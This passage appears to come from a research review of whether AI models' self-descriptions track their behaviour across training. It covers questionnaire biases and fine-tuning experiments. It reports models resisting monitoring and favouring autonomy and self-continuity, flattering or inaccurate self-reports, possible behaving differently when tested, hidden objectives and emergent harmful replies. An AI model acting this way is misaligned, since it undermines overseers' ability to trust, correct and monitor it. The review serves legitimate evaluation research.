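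The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the size of the rise in scale B, where only 4 of the 24 items are reverse-worded. After post-training, scores on the ordinary A items rose by .09 to .20, depending on the topic, while scores on the reverse-worded items about staying calm fell by .22. Since the researchers flip those items before scoring, models seem to have agreed more with both kinds. Meyer and colleagues' formula would put the general rise in agreement at .16 or more. A rise of .16 on the B items too would raise scale B by .16 × (20 − 4) ÷ 24, or about .11, which is more than half of the scale's .20 rise. This is a rough estimate, but Plisiecki and colleagues also warn that their raw scores are still confounded with a tendency to agree.

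### Answers that make a good impression

Balanced items don't remove every response style. A model that describes itself favorably, or that has been trained to give the approved answer, will agree with "I stay calm" and disagree with "I get upset". Meyer and colleagues point out that this pattern shows up in the trait estimate, not in the bias estimate.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found a bias towards socially desirable answers in models that are now old. Each model answered a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh conversation for each batch. As the batches grew from 1 item to 20, GPT-4 scored higher on extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. Its scores moved by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of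 the human population.

The scores probably shifted because the model could tell it was taking a personality test. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. A tendency to agree with every statement can't fully explain the shift, because reversing all the items should then have turned most of the rises into falls. Instead, it only cut the shift to about half a standard deviation.

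In later work, Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general tendency to give pleasing answers doesn't explain the biases. Their main procedure also presented one item at a time, which gives a model fewer clues that it is taking a test. Plisiecki and colleagues describe the denial of distress as socially desirable responding by proxy, because the people who prepared the training data are managing the impression the model gives. On this view, a model can give the desirable answer even when nothing in the conversation suggests a test.

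A developer could use Salecha and colleagues' method to look for one kind of reporting shift, though this proposal is also untested. The checkpoints from before and after training would each answer the firmness items one at a time and then in batches. If batching raises the score by 0.1 points before training and 0.5 points after, training has made the self-description depend more on recognising a test. An unchanged gap is less informative, because firmness training may have taught the model which answer its developer approves of, and a single item is enough to prompt that answer.

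## How well self-reports predict behaviour

Comparing questionnaire items with one another can't show whether a model has only learned to say it is firm, so researchers have to compare its answers with its behaviour. Most studies that do this test finished models and have no measurement from before training. They are still relevant to the firmness example, because a developer who takes a higher score to mean firmer behaviour is assuming that scores and behaviour are related.

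### Comparing models with one another

Early studies gave models personality tests written for people. When the scores failed to predict behaviour, the tests might have been at fault, because the traits that distinguish people may not distinguish models. Contreras avoided this problem by writing rating items that describe things models do. The answers of 25 models from 17 developers formed five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original, opinionated answers) and verbosity (unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers). Answers to the items for each trait agreed closely, with reliability coefficients of .93 or higher.

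To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each trait. A request for restaurant recommendations, for instance, gave a model the chance to be opinionated without asking it to be. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five traits, and three AI models rated the full set.

The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged only .09 across models, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

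#### Correcting for noise

Noisy ratings could also produce a low correlation. Random errors make a measure vary more widely but, on average, add nothing to its covariance with another measure, so they pull the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. Psychologists estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is called the correction for attenuation. To find the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, checked how well the halves agreed about the 25 models, and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half.

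| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

Verbosity is a partial exception. Noise alone would limit its correlation to √(.994 × .31) ≈ .56, where .994 is the reliability of the self-report, and the observed .40 is 71% of that limit. But dividing by .56 to correct for noise also widens the confidence interval, from [−.18, .70] to [−.32, 1.25], although no correlation can exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly (.12) with the number of words a model wrote.

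Noise is a less likely explanation for the guardedness result, because the raters agreed most about this trait and the correlation was still slightly negative. The correlation was positive in an earlier version of the analysis, but that disappeared when Contreras fixed a scoring error in which items pointing in opposite directions were averaged together.

### When AI judges agree with the self-report

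Human raters are expensive, so developers often have an AI model rate the replies. Contreras's results for responsiveness are a reason for some caution about this practice. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings, although the AI and human ratings agreed at .59.

Suppose self-reports, human ratings and AI judges' ratings had only real responsiveness in common, and call their correlations with it s, h and j. Self-reports and human ratings would then correlate at sh. The other two correlations would be sj and hj, and their product, shj², can't exceed sh because j is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or roughly .3. The observed correlation is .18, which suggests that self-reports and AI judges share something that human raters don't.

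With 25 models, chance could still explain the shortfall. A direct test of the difference between .53 and .18 gives p = .04, which would not be significant after correcting for the five traits tested. If the pattern is real, length and formatting don't explain it, because controlling for them raises the .53 to .67. Contreras thinks post-training may have given models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would influence both how they describe themselves and how they rate other models.

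The developer in the firmness example used human raters for the staged disputes. Replacing them with an AI judge could make the behavioural measure agree with the questionnaires for a reason unrelated to firmness.

### Questionnaires written for people

Personality tests designed for people don't predict models' behaviour well either, although the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) first compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers on five of the six scales varied less when the researchers repeated the test.

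Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models, all now old, several tasks from psychology. These included a card game that tempts players to take risks, a test of stereotyped associations and questions about how confident the model was in its factual answers. The task closest to a test of firmness used moral dilemmas. A model answered each dilemma on its own, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

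Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% pointed in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what chance would produce. This shows that the models' self-descriptions don't relate to their behaviour the way people's do. It is weaker evidence that the self-descriptions contain no information. If models that called themselves agreeable reliably gave in less often, for example, a researcher could still use their self-descriptions to predict their behaviour.

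The experiment with personas is closer to the developer's problem because it changed the models' instructions and measured both self-reports and conduct. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the instruction changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal but had very little effect on their conduct. Holding other traits constant, a score one standard deviation higher on agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the instruction by roughly 40 to 80, depending on how the researchers worded the persona. For switching in the moral dilemmas, the same figure was between 0.95 and 1.4. The instruction was only a prompt, however, and training might change conduct more easily.

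Card games and staged dilemmas still differ from ordinary use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real queries, ranging from requests to chatbots to letters to an advice column, each with several prewritten replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in short questionnaires and said how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if people who scored high on that trait tended to identify with the reply. Song and colleagues then computed the probability of each reply under eight open models.

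Each model had two rankings of ten values and two of the five main personality traits. In each pair, one ranking came from a questionnaire and the other from the probabilities. The average rank correlation within each pair was .31 for values and .26 for personality. Two questionnaires on the same subject agreed much better, at .74 and .77. A ranking of five traits is coarse, though, and the results for individual models ranged from −.50 to .90.

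On the longer value questionnaire, grouping items by the value they measured explained on average 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% for a random grouping. Grouping by value explained 4% of the variation in the probabilities of the replies, no more than a random grouping would. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can answer related items alike without having a stable disposition.

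Their behavioural measure has its own weakness, because a reply's probability depends on its length and wording as well as on the value it expresses. As a check, they ranked the prewritten replies to each query by probability, together with ten replies the model had generated. The most probable prewritten reply typically came fourth out of 15, so the prewritten replies were at least plausible for the models to give.

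### Is the answer about this model?

A self-description that predicts a model's behaviour may contain nothing specific to that model. It could describe AI assistants in general and be accurate because the model behaves like most of them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a study to distinguish such general descriptions from model-specific ones.

The researchers measured nine kinds of behaviour in nine models, three of which they tested both with and without reasoning. One test measures something close to firmness. A model answers multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, the user insists a different option is correct, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. They then check how well different predictions match the model's pattern across subjects. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B directly how often it would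 give in, it answered 0% for every subject.

The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behaviour over all the models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its measured behaviour in other situations | .19 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
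| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | .28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test items | .35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

Asking the model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, gave slightly better predictions, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The general question is the decisive control because it gives the model the same information and changes only whose behaviour it has to predict. If a model had special knowledge of itself and used it in its answers, the general question should have given worse predictions. The correlation of .24 is therefore not good evidence of even modest self-knowledge.

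An invented example shows how general knowledge can look like self-knowledge. Suppose AI assistants typically hold their position in 80% of disputes about arithmetic, 60% about history and 40% about ethics. One model holds its position in 90%, 70% and 80%, so it is unusually firm about ethics. If it predicts the typical figures for itself, the correlation with its own conduct is .5, although the prediction misses that firmness. Asking the model about AI assistants in general would produce the same figures and correlation, which would reveal that its answer wasn't about itself.

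Models' answers about themselves predicted their own behaviour at .27 and other models' behaviour almost as well, at .25. On some tests, such as accuracy in different subjects, models behave so similarly that there is little individual behaviour to predict. But in a test of whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-predictions made with the exact items still reached only .11. That figure is rough because the test had only seven situations.

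The self-predictions may contain a little information specific to each model. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions made with the exact items still had a partial correlation of .12 with its own behaviour, though a careful reading of the items could also produce this. The newer, larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

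#### The flattering bias

One clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favourable estimates than they did for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On the accuracy test, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher.

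If a model underpredicts how much it will give way, and does so by the same amount every time, a correlation won't detect the bias, because subtracting a constant from every prediction leaves the pattern unchanged. The bias would cancel out in a comparison before and after training if it stayed stable, but firmness training might well enlarge it by teaching the model that giving way is a fault.

The control also doesn't show why the answers are so generic. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that a model has accurate information about itself but withholds it when the question is about "you". Either way, a developer who has only the answers learns little about how that model behaves.

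### Stated intentions about a particular task

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *The Personality Illusion*. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues argue that earlier studies expected broad traits to predict specific behaviour too well. In people, such traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour, whereas stated intentions about that behaviour reach about .47. They therefore wrote items tied to a task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

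A later study tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier one. Each model took the questionnaire and the task under 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and question variants. The study calculated correlations across these combinations, separately for each model. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of .40 on three of the tasks. Broad personality traits barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions.

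On the fourth task, the test of stereotyped associations, the correlation was −.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a reversal because similar findings exist in people. The self-report is therefore useful for predicting behaviour on this task, but misleading if read literally.

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the results depended on the task:

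| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Risk in the card game | .22 | .12 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | .47 | −.07 |

The last row matters most for firmness. Models' descriptions of their readiness to give in were fairly consistent across the two arrangements (.59), but their behaviour in one arrangement didn't predict their behaviour in the other (−.02). Answering the questions first apparently changed what the models did. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. The correlation of .47 is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a user who hasn't just given it a questionnaire.

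The honesty result is more promising because it held when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. But only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. Both conversations also used the same system prompt, so the prompt, rather than a lasting trait, could explain why the answers matched the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues treat the honesty result as provisional because the design of that task prevented one of their checks for response style.

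The developer's firmness items describe specific behaviour, so they avoid the weakness of items about broad traits. But for this kind of behaviour, the relationship between self-reports and what the model did disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations.

### What these correlations say about a change

These studies correlate self-reports with behaviour across different models, different traits, or different situations and settings for the same model. None compares a finished model with its own earlier checkpoint the way the developer wants to, so the correlations can be low even if the questionnaire measures every change correctly.

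Suppose four models score 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 for firmness and hold their position in 50%, 40%, 40% and 50% of disputes. The correlation between score and rate across the models is zero. If training then raises each model's rate by 20 percentage points and its score by 0.6 points, the correlation is still zero, even though score and firmness rose together in every model. The constant α in the equation for a score differs between models, which hides the relationship when models are compared, but it cancels when the developer subtracts a model's earlier score from its later one.

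A high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose the same four models hold their position in 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of disputes, and their questionnaire scores correlate perfectly with those rates. If a developer then trains all four only to call themselves firm, each score might rise by 0.8 points while behaviour stays the same. The correlation would still be perfect, but the scores would wrongly suggest that all four models had become firmer.

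The studies do, however, give the developer a reason not to assume that the reporting shift is zero. Models describe themselves differently largely because their developers trained them differently. If those descriptions have little to do with behaviour, training must often change one without a matching change in the other. The studies don't show how large the shift is in a particular case, since a short course of firmness training changes a model far less than the whole of its post-training does.

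### When behaviour is a poor criterion

All these comparisons use behaviour as the criterion, so when self-reports and behaviour disagree, the behaviour counts as correct. This is reasonable in principle for firmness, but researchers observe only a sample of behaviour, and that sample can be misleading.

Contreras's results depend heavily on which requests are included. The correlation between self-reported guardedness and human ratings was −.14 over all 20 requests, but .35 over the four written to bring out guardedness. The correlation for responsiveness moved the other way, from .18 to −.42. Contreras doesn't put much weight on the smaller sets, which contain only six to nine ratings per model on average, but a different mix of requests could have led to a different conclusion.

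Mechanical counts aren't necessarily more reliable than human ratings. Contreras also counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, and raters found the models that used more of them *less* guarded (−.42). The list had probably picked up polite deflections. A developer who counted phrases such as "you're right" as evidence that a model had given way could make a similar mistake, because a model can say this and still keep its answer.

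Some tests also require knowledge other than self-knowledge. To predict how often it will abandon a *correct* answer, a model has to know which of its answers are correct. Blandfort and Pawar point out that it cannot learn this from insight into its own responses. A fairer test of a model's self-report about its firmness would count every abandoned answer, right or wrong.

Models that recognise a test create a more serious problem. In 24 published scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in 20 attempts at each. It may be safe in such situations, or it may have recognised the scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar left these results out of their correlations because a constant rate leaves no variation to predict. They say their controls can't detect whether a model knew it was being tested.

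When a model recognises a test, an accurate self-report can look false, just as a false one looked accurate for the invented copy that was firm only in tests. If that copy said it holds its position in 40% of disputes, it would be right about ordinary use. But a researcher who trusted the staged disputes, where it holds its position 90% of the time, would conclude that it underestimates its firmness by 50 percentage points.

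## Experiments that measure self-reports and behaviour before and after training

A few research groups have trained a model and compared its self-reports and behaviour with those of the original. These experiments are closer to the firmness developer's situation than the studies of finished models are. Their results depend heavily on the training data, including whether any of it described the model.

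Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

### Models that learned to misbehave

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad output can make a model behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model is misaligned if it doesn't behave as its developers intend, and researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. It is a good test of self-reports because the training examples can change a model's behaviour broadly without describing the model.

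*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) built on *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In that earlier study, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code or make high-risk decisions. The models could later describe the tendencies they had learned, although the training data contained only examples of them. A model's self-description can therefore follow its behaviour even when the model isn't trained to describe itself, but this doesn't show that the two change by matching amounts.

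Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether a model's self-description would also follow if its behaviour changed back. They trained one copy of each of three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then "realigned" the same copies by training them on the trivia questions with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure solutions.

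The researchers measured behaviour with 320 prompts that invite insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model replied to every prompt ten times, an AI judge rated the replies, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. The models also rated themselves on six pairs of words, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. One of the four question formats was indirect. For example, the researchers told a model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then noted which language it used.

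Both scales run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful or misaligned. The three numbers in each cell are for the original, misaligned and realigned versions.

| Training data and model size | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | .07 → .80 → .18 | .01 → .69 → .06 |
| Trivia, mini | .08 → .60 → .52 | .02 → .67 → .26 |
| Trivia, nano | .07 → .73 → .60 | .09 → .65 → .14 |
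| Code, full | .07 → .41 → .17 | .01 → .51 → .14 |
| Code, mini | .08 → .56 → .32 | .02 → .28 → .29 |
| Code, nano | .07 → .21 → .23 | .09 → .35 → .23 |

On average, self-ratings rose from .04 to .53, then fell to .19. The models also chose between aligned and misaligned actions in hypothetical scenarios, and the share of misaligned choices rose from .02 to .56, then fell to .10. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was .79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports track a model's actual alignment.

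The first round of training supports this conclusion better than the second. In the first round, harmfulness and self-ratings rose in all six models, and the models whose behaviour changed most tended to have the largest changes in self-rating (a correlation of about .7). In the second round, realignment, the mini trivia model's self-rating fell by .41 while its harmfulness fell by only .08. In the mini code model, harmfulness fell by .24 and the self-rating didn't fall at all. The correlation between the two changes is about .5 over the six models, and practically zero without the full trivia model. Six models are too few to show much more than that self-ratings matched behaviour less closely in the second round.

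#### Why the small trivia models may have changed their answers

A reporting shift is one possible explanation. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly may also give the wrong answer to "Do you consider yourself honest or dishonest?", which for a previously honest model is "dishonest". Training on correct answers would undo this habit and lower the self-rating, even if the model still gave harmful advice. This is a conjecture, but Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that training on misaligned data may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection.

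The other explanation is that the behavioural measure hid a real improvement, because it counted only the worst of ten replies. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time. At least one of its ten replies will then be harmful for 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of prompts. If realignment cuts the rate to 7%, that share falls only to 52%. The model would be giving about two thirds fewer harmful replies, so a large drop in its self-rating would be justified. Measuring average harmfulness over all ten replies would help to decide between the two explanations.

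The results also depend on which self-report is used. The trivia models looked much more misaligned when they chose between two words than when they rated themselves on a numerical scale. On a published questionnaire about moral values, the trivia models' answers moved away from the original models' moral leanings, while the code models' answers expressed those leanings slightly more strongly.

This experiment has the right basic design for the firmness developer, because it measures behaviour as well as self-reports and the training data didn't describe the model. It shows that a large change in behaviour can bring a large change in self-description. But the two scales have no common unit, so we can't tell whether a self-rating of .53 is too high or too low for a harmfulness of .55, or how large any reporting shift is.

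### Similar conduct with opposite self-descriptions

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether self-reports follow behaviour equally well after training on different kinds of harmful data. They trained six copies of an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, one on insecure code and the other five on bad or risky advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. The data again contained examples of bad behaviour but no descriptions of the model.

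Besides completing the earlier self-rating, the model read descriptions of two AI systems, one cautious and one harmful, and answered a simpler question about which it resembled more closely. The behavioural measure in the table is the share of 350 prompts for which at least one of ten replies was clearly harmful.

| Training data | Harmful replies | Identified with the harmful system |
|---|---|---|
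| Finance, medicine or extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Law | 92% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

The law model behaved about as badly as the finance, medicine and sports models but described itself in the opposite way. Without a reporting shift, equally harmful models would have given similar answers, so at least one of the two groups must have a reporting shift, unless the worst-of-ten measure misses a real difference in their behaviour. The comparison can't show which group. Llama 3.1 70B had the same split, though less sharply. Its finance, medicine and sports versions identified with the harmful system 76–95% of the time, and the others 1–14% of the time.

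The split is less absolute than the zeros in the table suggest. On the earlier self-rating, the law, security and code models rose from .04 to between .28 and .41, and the GPT-4.1 code models averaged .40 on the same pair of words, "aligned" and "misaligned". So these models described themselves as somewhat worse than before. A choice between two extremes can miss such a change, particularly because Weckauff and colleagues scored each pair of descriptions by the majority of ten answers. A model that chose the harmful system in 15% of single answers would almost always score 0%.

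#### Self-reports that agree with each other

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own replies, either harmful or harmless, next to a reply of the opposite kind from the original Qwen model, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The finance model picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The code model picked 97% of its own harmless replies and 14% of its harmful ones.

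Neither model seems to have recognised its own writing. Each picked the reply that matched its description of itself. The code model's two self-reports therefore agreed, but both misrepresented much of its behaviour, so a developer couldn't have found the error by adding another question of this kind.

Even when a model's self-reports are accurate, they may not come from knowledge of how it behaves. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on bad financial advice teaches the model to play a malicious character, which would also call itself malicious. The description and the behaviour would then match because they belong to the same character. It is less clear why training on law, security or code produced the behaviour without the matching description, and Weckauff and colleagues don't know which properties of the data were responsible.

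Validating a questionnaire once may not be enough to make it reliable after later training. A developer might find that self-reports tracked behaviour after training on disputes about history, but still get misleading answers after training on disputes about medicine.

### Teaching a model to predict itself

If models describe themselves poorly, a developer could try to teach them how they behave. Blandfort and Pawar, whose prediction tests found little self-knowledge specific to each model, tried this with four models. They trained each model on direct descriptions of itself, using figures that were accurate when collected. A typical example listed several questions, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct answer was the number they had measured for that model, such as 83.

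From these records, the researchers calculated how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then tested whether the model could predict this gap for kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Before training, the correlation between prediction and behaviour ranged from −.17 to .76. After training, it ranged from .71 to .95, whether they compared the predictions with the model's old or new behaviour.

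Blandfort and Pawar needed both comparisons because the training had also changed the behaviour. The gap moved by .27 in Llama 3.3 70B, but by only about .05 in Gemma and .04 in DeepSeek. They conclude that the trained Llama's self-reports partly described the model as it was before training.

Suppose a model holds its position in 40% of disputes, and its developer trains it to report that figure. If the training also raises the rate to 55%, the model's answer of 40% is now 15 percentage points too low. The developer could measure again and train the model to report 55%, but this might change the rate again. The answer becomes correct only if training the model to report its measured rate eventually stops changing that rate.

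Self-reports can also become more accurate because the model's behaviour has moved closer to them. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-report and its behaviour rose by .41 after training. But predictions based on the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, by .12, because Gemma had become more like those models. Blandfort and Pawar therefore count only the remaining .29 as a gain in self-knowledge. For Llama, the correlation rose by .22, of which .13 came from more typical behaviour.

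If self-reports and behaviour agree more after training, a developer should therefore check which of them changed. These gains also did not extend consistently to the researchers' other tests.

### When descriptions are the training material

Descriptions of AI can enter training as early as pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For some models, the text included millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and acted well. For another version, it included documents in which AI systems acted badly. The documents ranged from news articles to research papers and film plots, and described AI systems in general.

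The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
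|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good documents partly survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After the same post-training, the model trained on the bad documents also chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, which was the opposite of the expected effect.

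Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as a measure of how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. The results therefore don't show whether the good documents changed what the models would do or only what they say an AI would do. A model could learn from the documents that AI systems pick the responsible option and then give that answer without acting on it. The result for the other scenarios shows that the models didn't just memorise the answers to particular questions, but they may still have learned a general rule about which option to name. To test whether their behaviour changed too, researchers would have to give the models real tasks, for example with tools that they could misuse.

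#### Training a model to say that it is conscious

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *The Consciousness Cluster*, trained GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, which it normally denies. The model then expressed preferences that were not in the training data. According to Weckauff and colleagues, these included preferences for autonomy and for keeping its identity, and resistance to monitoring.

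The design depends on keeping such preferences out of the training answers, which described the model but didn't supply the responses that the researchers later measured. In a comment on the study, Chua warns against including an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down", because training on it would teach the model what to prefer. The experiment also included a control model trained on short answers that had the same format but didn't claim consciousness.

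A commenter on the LessWrong post about *The Consciousness Cluster* finds the new preferences unsurprising. The commenter argues that most serious views connect consciousness with moral worth, so a model that considers itself conscious will infer that it deserves autonomy, privacy and continued existence. If this is right, learning one claim can change a model's answers to many questions that the training didn't cover. Similarly, a model that has learned to call itself "principled" might rate itself higher on every firmness item, although none of those items resembles the training text.

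Stated preferences are self-reports, so researchers need another measure to tell whether behaviour changed along with the stated identity. Weckauff and colleagues provide some evidence from training Qwen on 600 examples from the consciousness study, in which an assistant claims consciousness and feelings but still calls itself an AI. They did this either before or after training it on the bad advice about finance, medicine or sports, and compared the results with training on the bad advice alone.

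When the consciousness training, which used self-descriptions, came first, the models later rated themselves as more misaligned, but the share of harmful replies hardly changed. This is close to a direct measurement of a reporting shift.

When the consciousness training came last, both the self-rating and the share of harmful replies fell. Training the models to *deny* consciousness reduced harmful replies by a similar amount, so claiming to be conscious probably wasn't what caused the drop in harmful replies. Weckauff and colleagues point out that both sets of examples show an assistant reflecting on its nature as an AI, which may have strengthened the ordinary, well-behaved assistant character.

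The evidence that a model's stated identity changes its behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it changes its other answers. Hao and Ho's models, which learned to identify with their weights, also showed their new preferences in written scenarios. Training on descriptions may still change behaviour, but a developer would have to observe the behaviour to know.

### Scores that move after unrelated training

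In the studies described so far, the training had at least some connection with what the researchers measured. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that a questionnaire score can also change when the training has no obvious connection with what the questionnaire measures. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements about politics and society, and the answers are converted into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

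Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets. Four contained political text, such as news articles and conversations. The other four were meant to be neutral and included film reviews and mathematics. They then gave the test to every version under many combinations of prompts and sampling settings and compared the scores with those of the original models.

Two scores, four models and four datasets of each kind gave 32 comparisons each for neutral and political text. The score changed significantly in 26 of the neutral comparisons and 24 of the political ones. Llama 3 8B changed 48% of its answers after training on mathematics and 46% after training on political questions and answers.

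These figures count significant changes, so they don't show that neutral and political text moved the scores equally far. The researchers also treated answers under different prompts as separate observations, although those answers came from the same trained model. They did repeat the training on one dataset with three random seeds and found no significant differences between the results. Since they measured no political behaviour outside the questionnaire, they can't tell a change in political leaning from a reporting shift. But it's hard to believe that training on mathematics really changed the model's leaning, and Kamal and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt the test.

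Some of the 1.2-point rise that the firmness developer measured might have followed any fine-tuning, because training can change how a model follows instructions, how long its answers are or which numbers it prefers. To find out, the developer needs to train a placebo copy of the model on material unrelated to firmness but similar in length and format. If the placebo copy's score rose by 0.3 points, only the other 0.9 points could be due to what the firmness training taught.

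Those 0.9 points could still include a learned claim to be firm, which the placebo training would not have taught. The placebo copy's own 0.3 points may reflect a change in behaviour rather than in reporting, since training on mathematical proofs might make a model more reluctant to drop a correct answer. The developer should therefore stage disputes with the placebo copy too.

Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment would have been easier to interpret if it had included a control: a copy of the original model trained only on correct trivia answers. Their realigned models had already been trained on wrong answers or insecure code, so the control was needed to show how much harmless training alone changes a self-rating.

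### Rewarding honest self-reports

Some researchers change models' self-reports on purpose, and Weckauff and colleagues mention two recent examples. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit misbehaviour in a separate output called a confession. In *Spilling the Beans* (2026), Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to report on themselves, and the training generalised to admitting hidden objectives.

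When honesty training makes a model's self-ratings more accurate, the change counts as a reporting shift, but that doesn't make it harmful. Suppose another invented model holds its position in 40% of disputes, for which an accurate firmness rating would be 2.6, but rates itself 3.8. After honesty training, it rates itself 2.7 and behaves exactly as before. The 1.1-point fall is all reporting shift, yet the questionnaire now measures the model's firmness more accurately.

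The developer should therefore do the honesty training before the first measurement. Suppose firmness training then raises the model's rate to 60%, for which the accurate rating is 3.4. If the model still overrates itself by only 0.1 points, its score rises from 2.7 to 3.5, the correct change of 0.8. But if the firmness training brings back the old overrating of 1.2 points, the score rises to 4.6, a change of 1.9, which is more than twice the true change.

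Alternatively, the developer could copy the checkpoints from before and after firmness training, give both copies the same honesty training, and question only the copies. Firmness training then couldn't undo the honesty training. But the copies may no longer behave like the originals, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they taught models to predict themselves. The developer would therefore have to stage disputes with the copies as well.

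Training that rewards admissions of weakness may teach a model to say that it gives in to users when it doesn't. It is safer to reward reports that match a record of what the model did, whether or not they are flattering.

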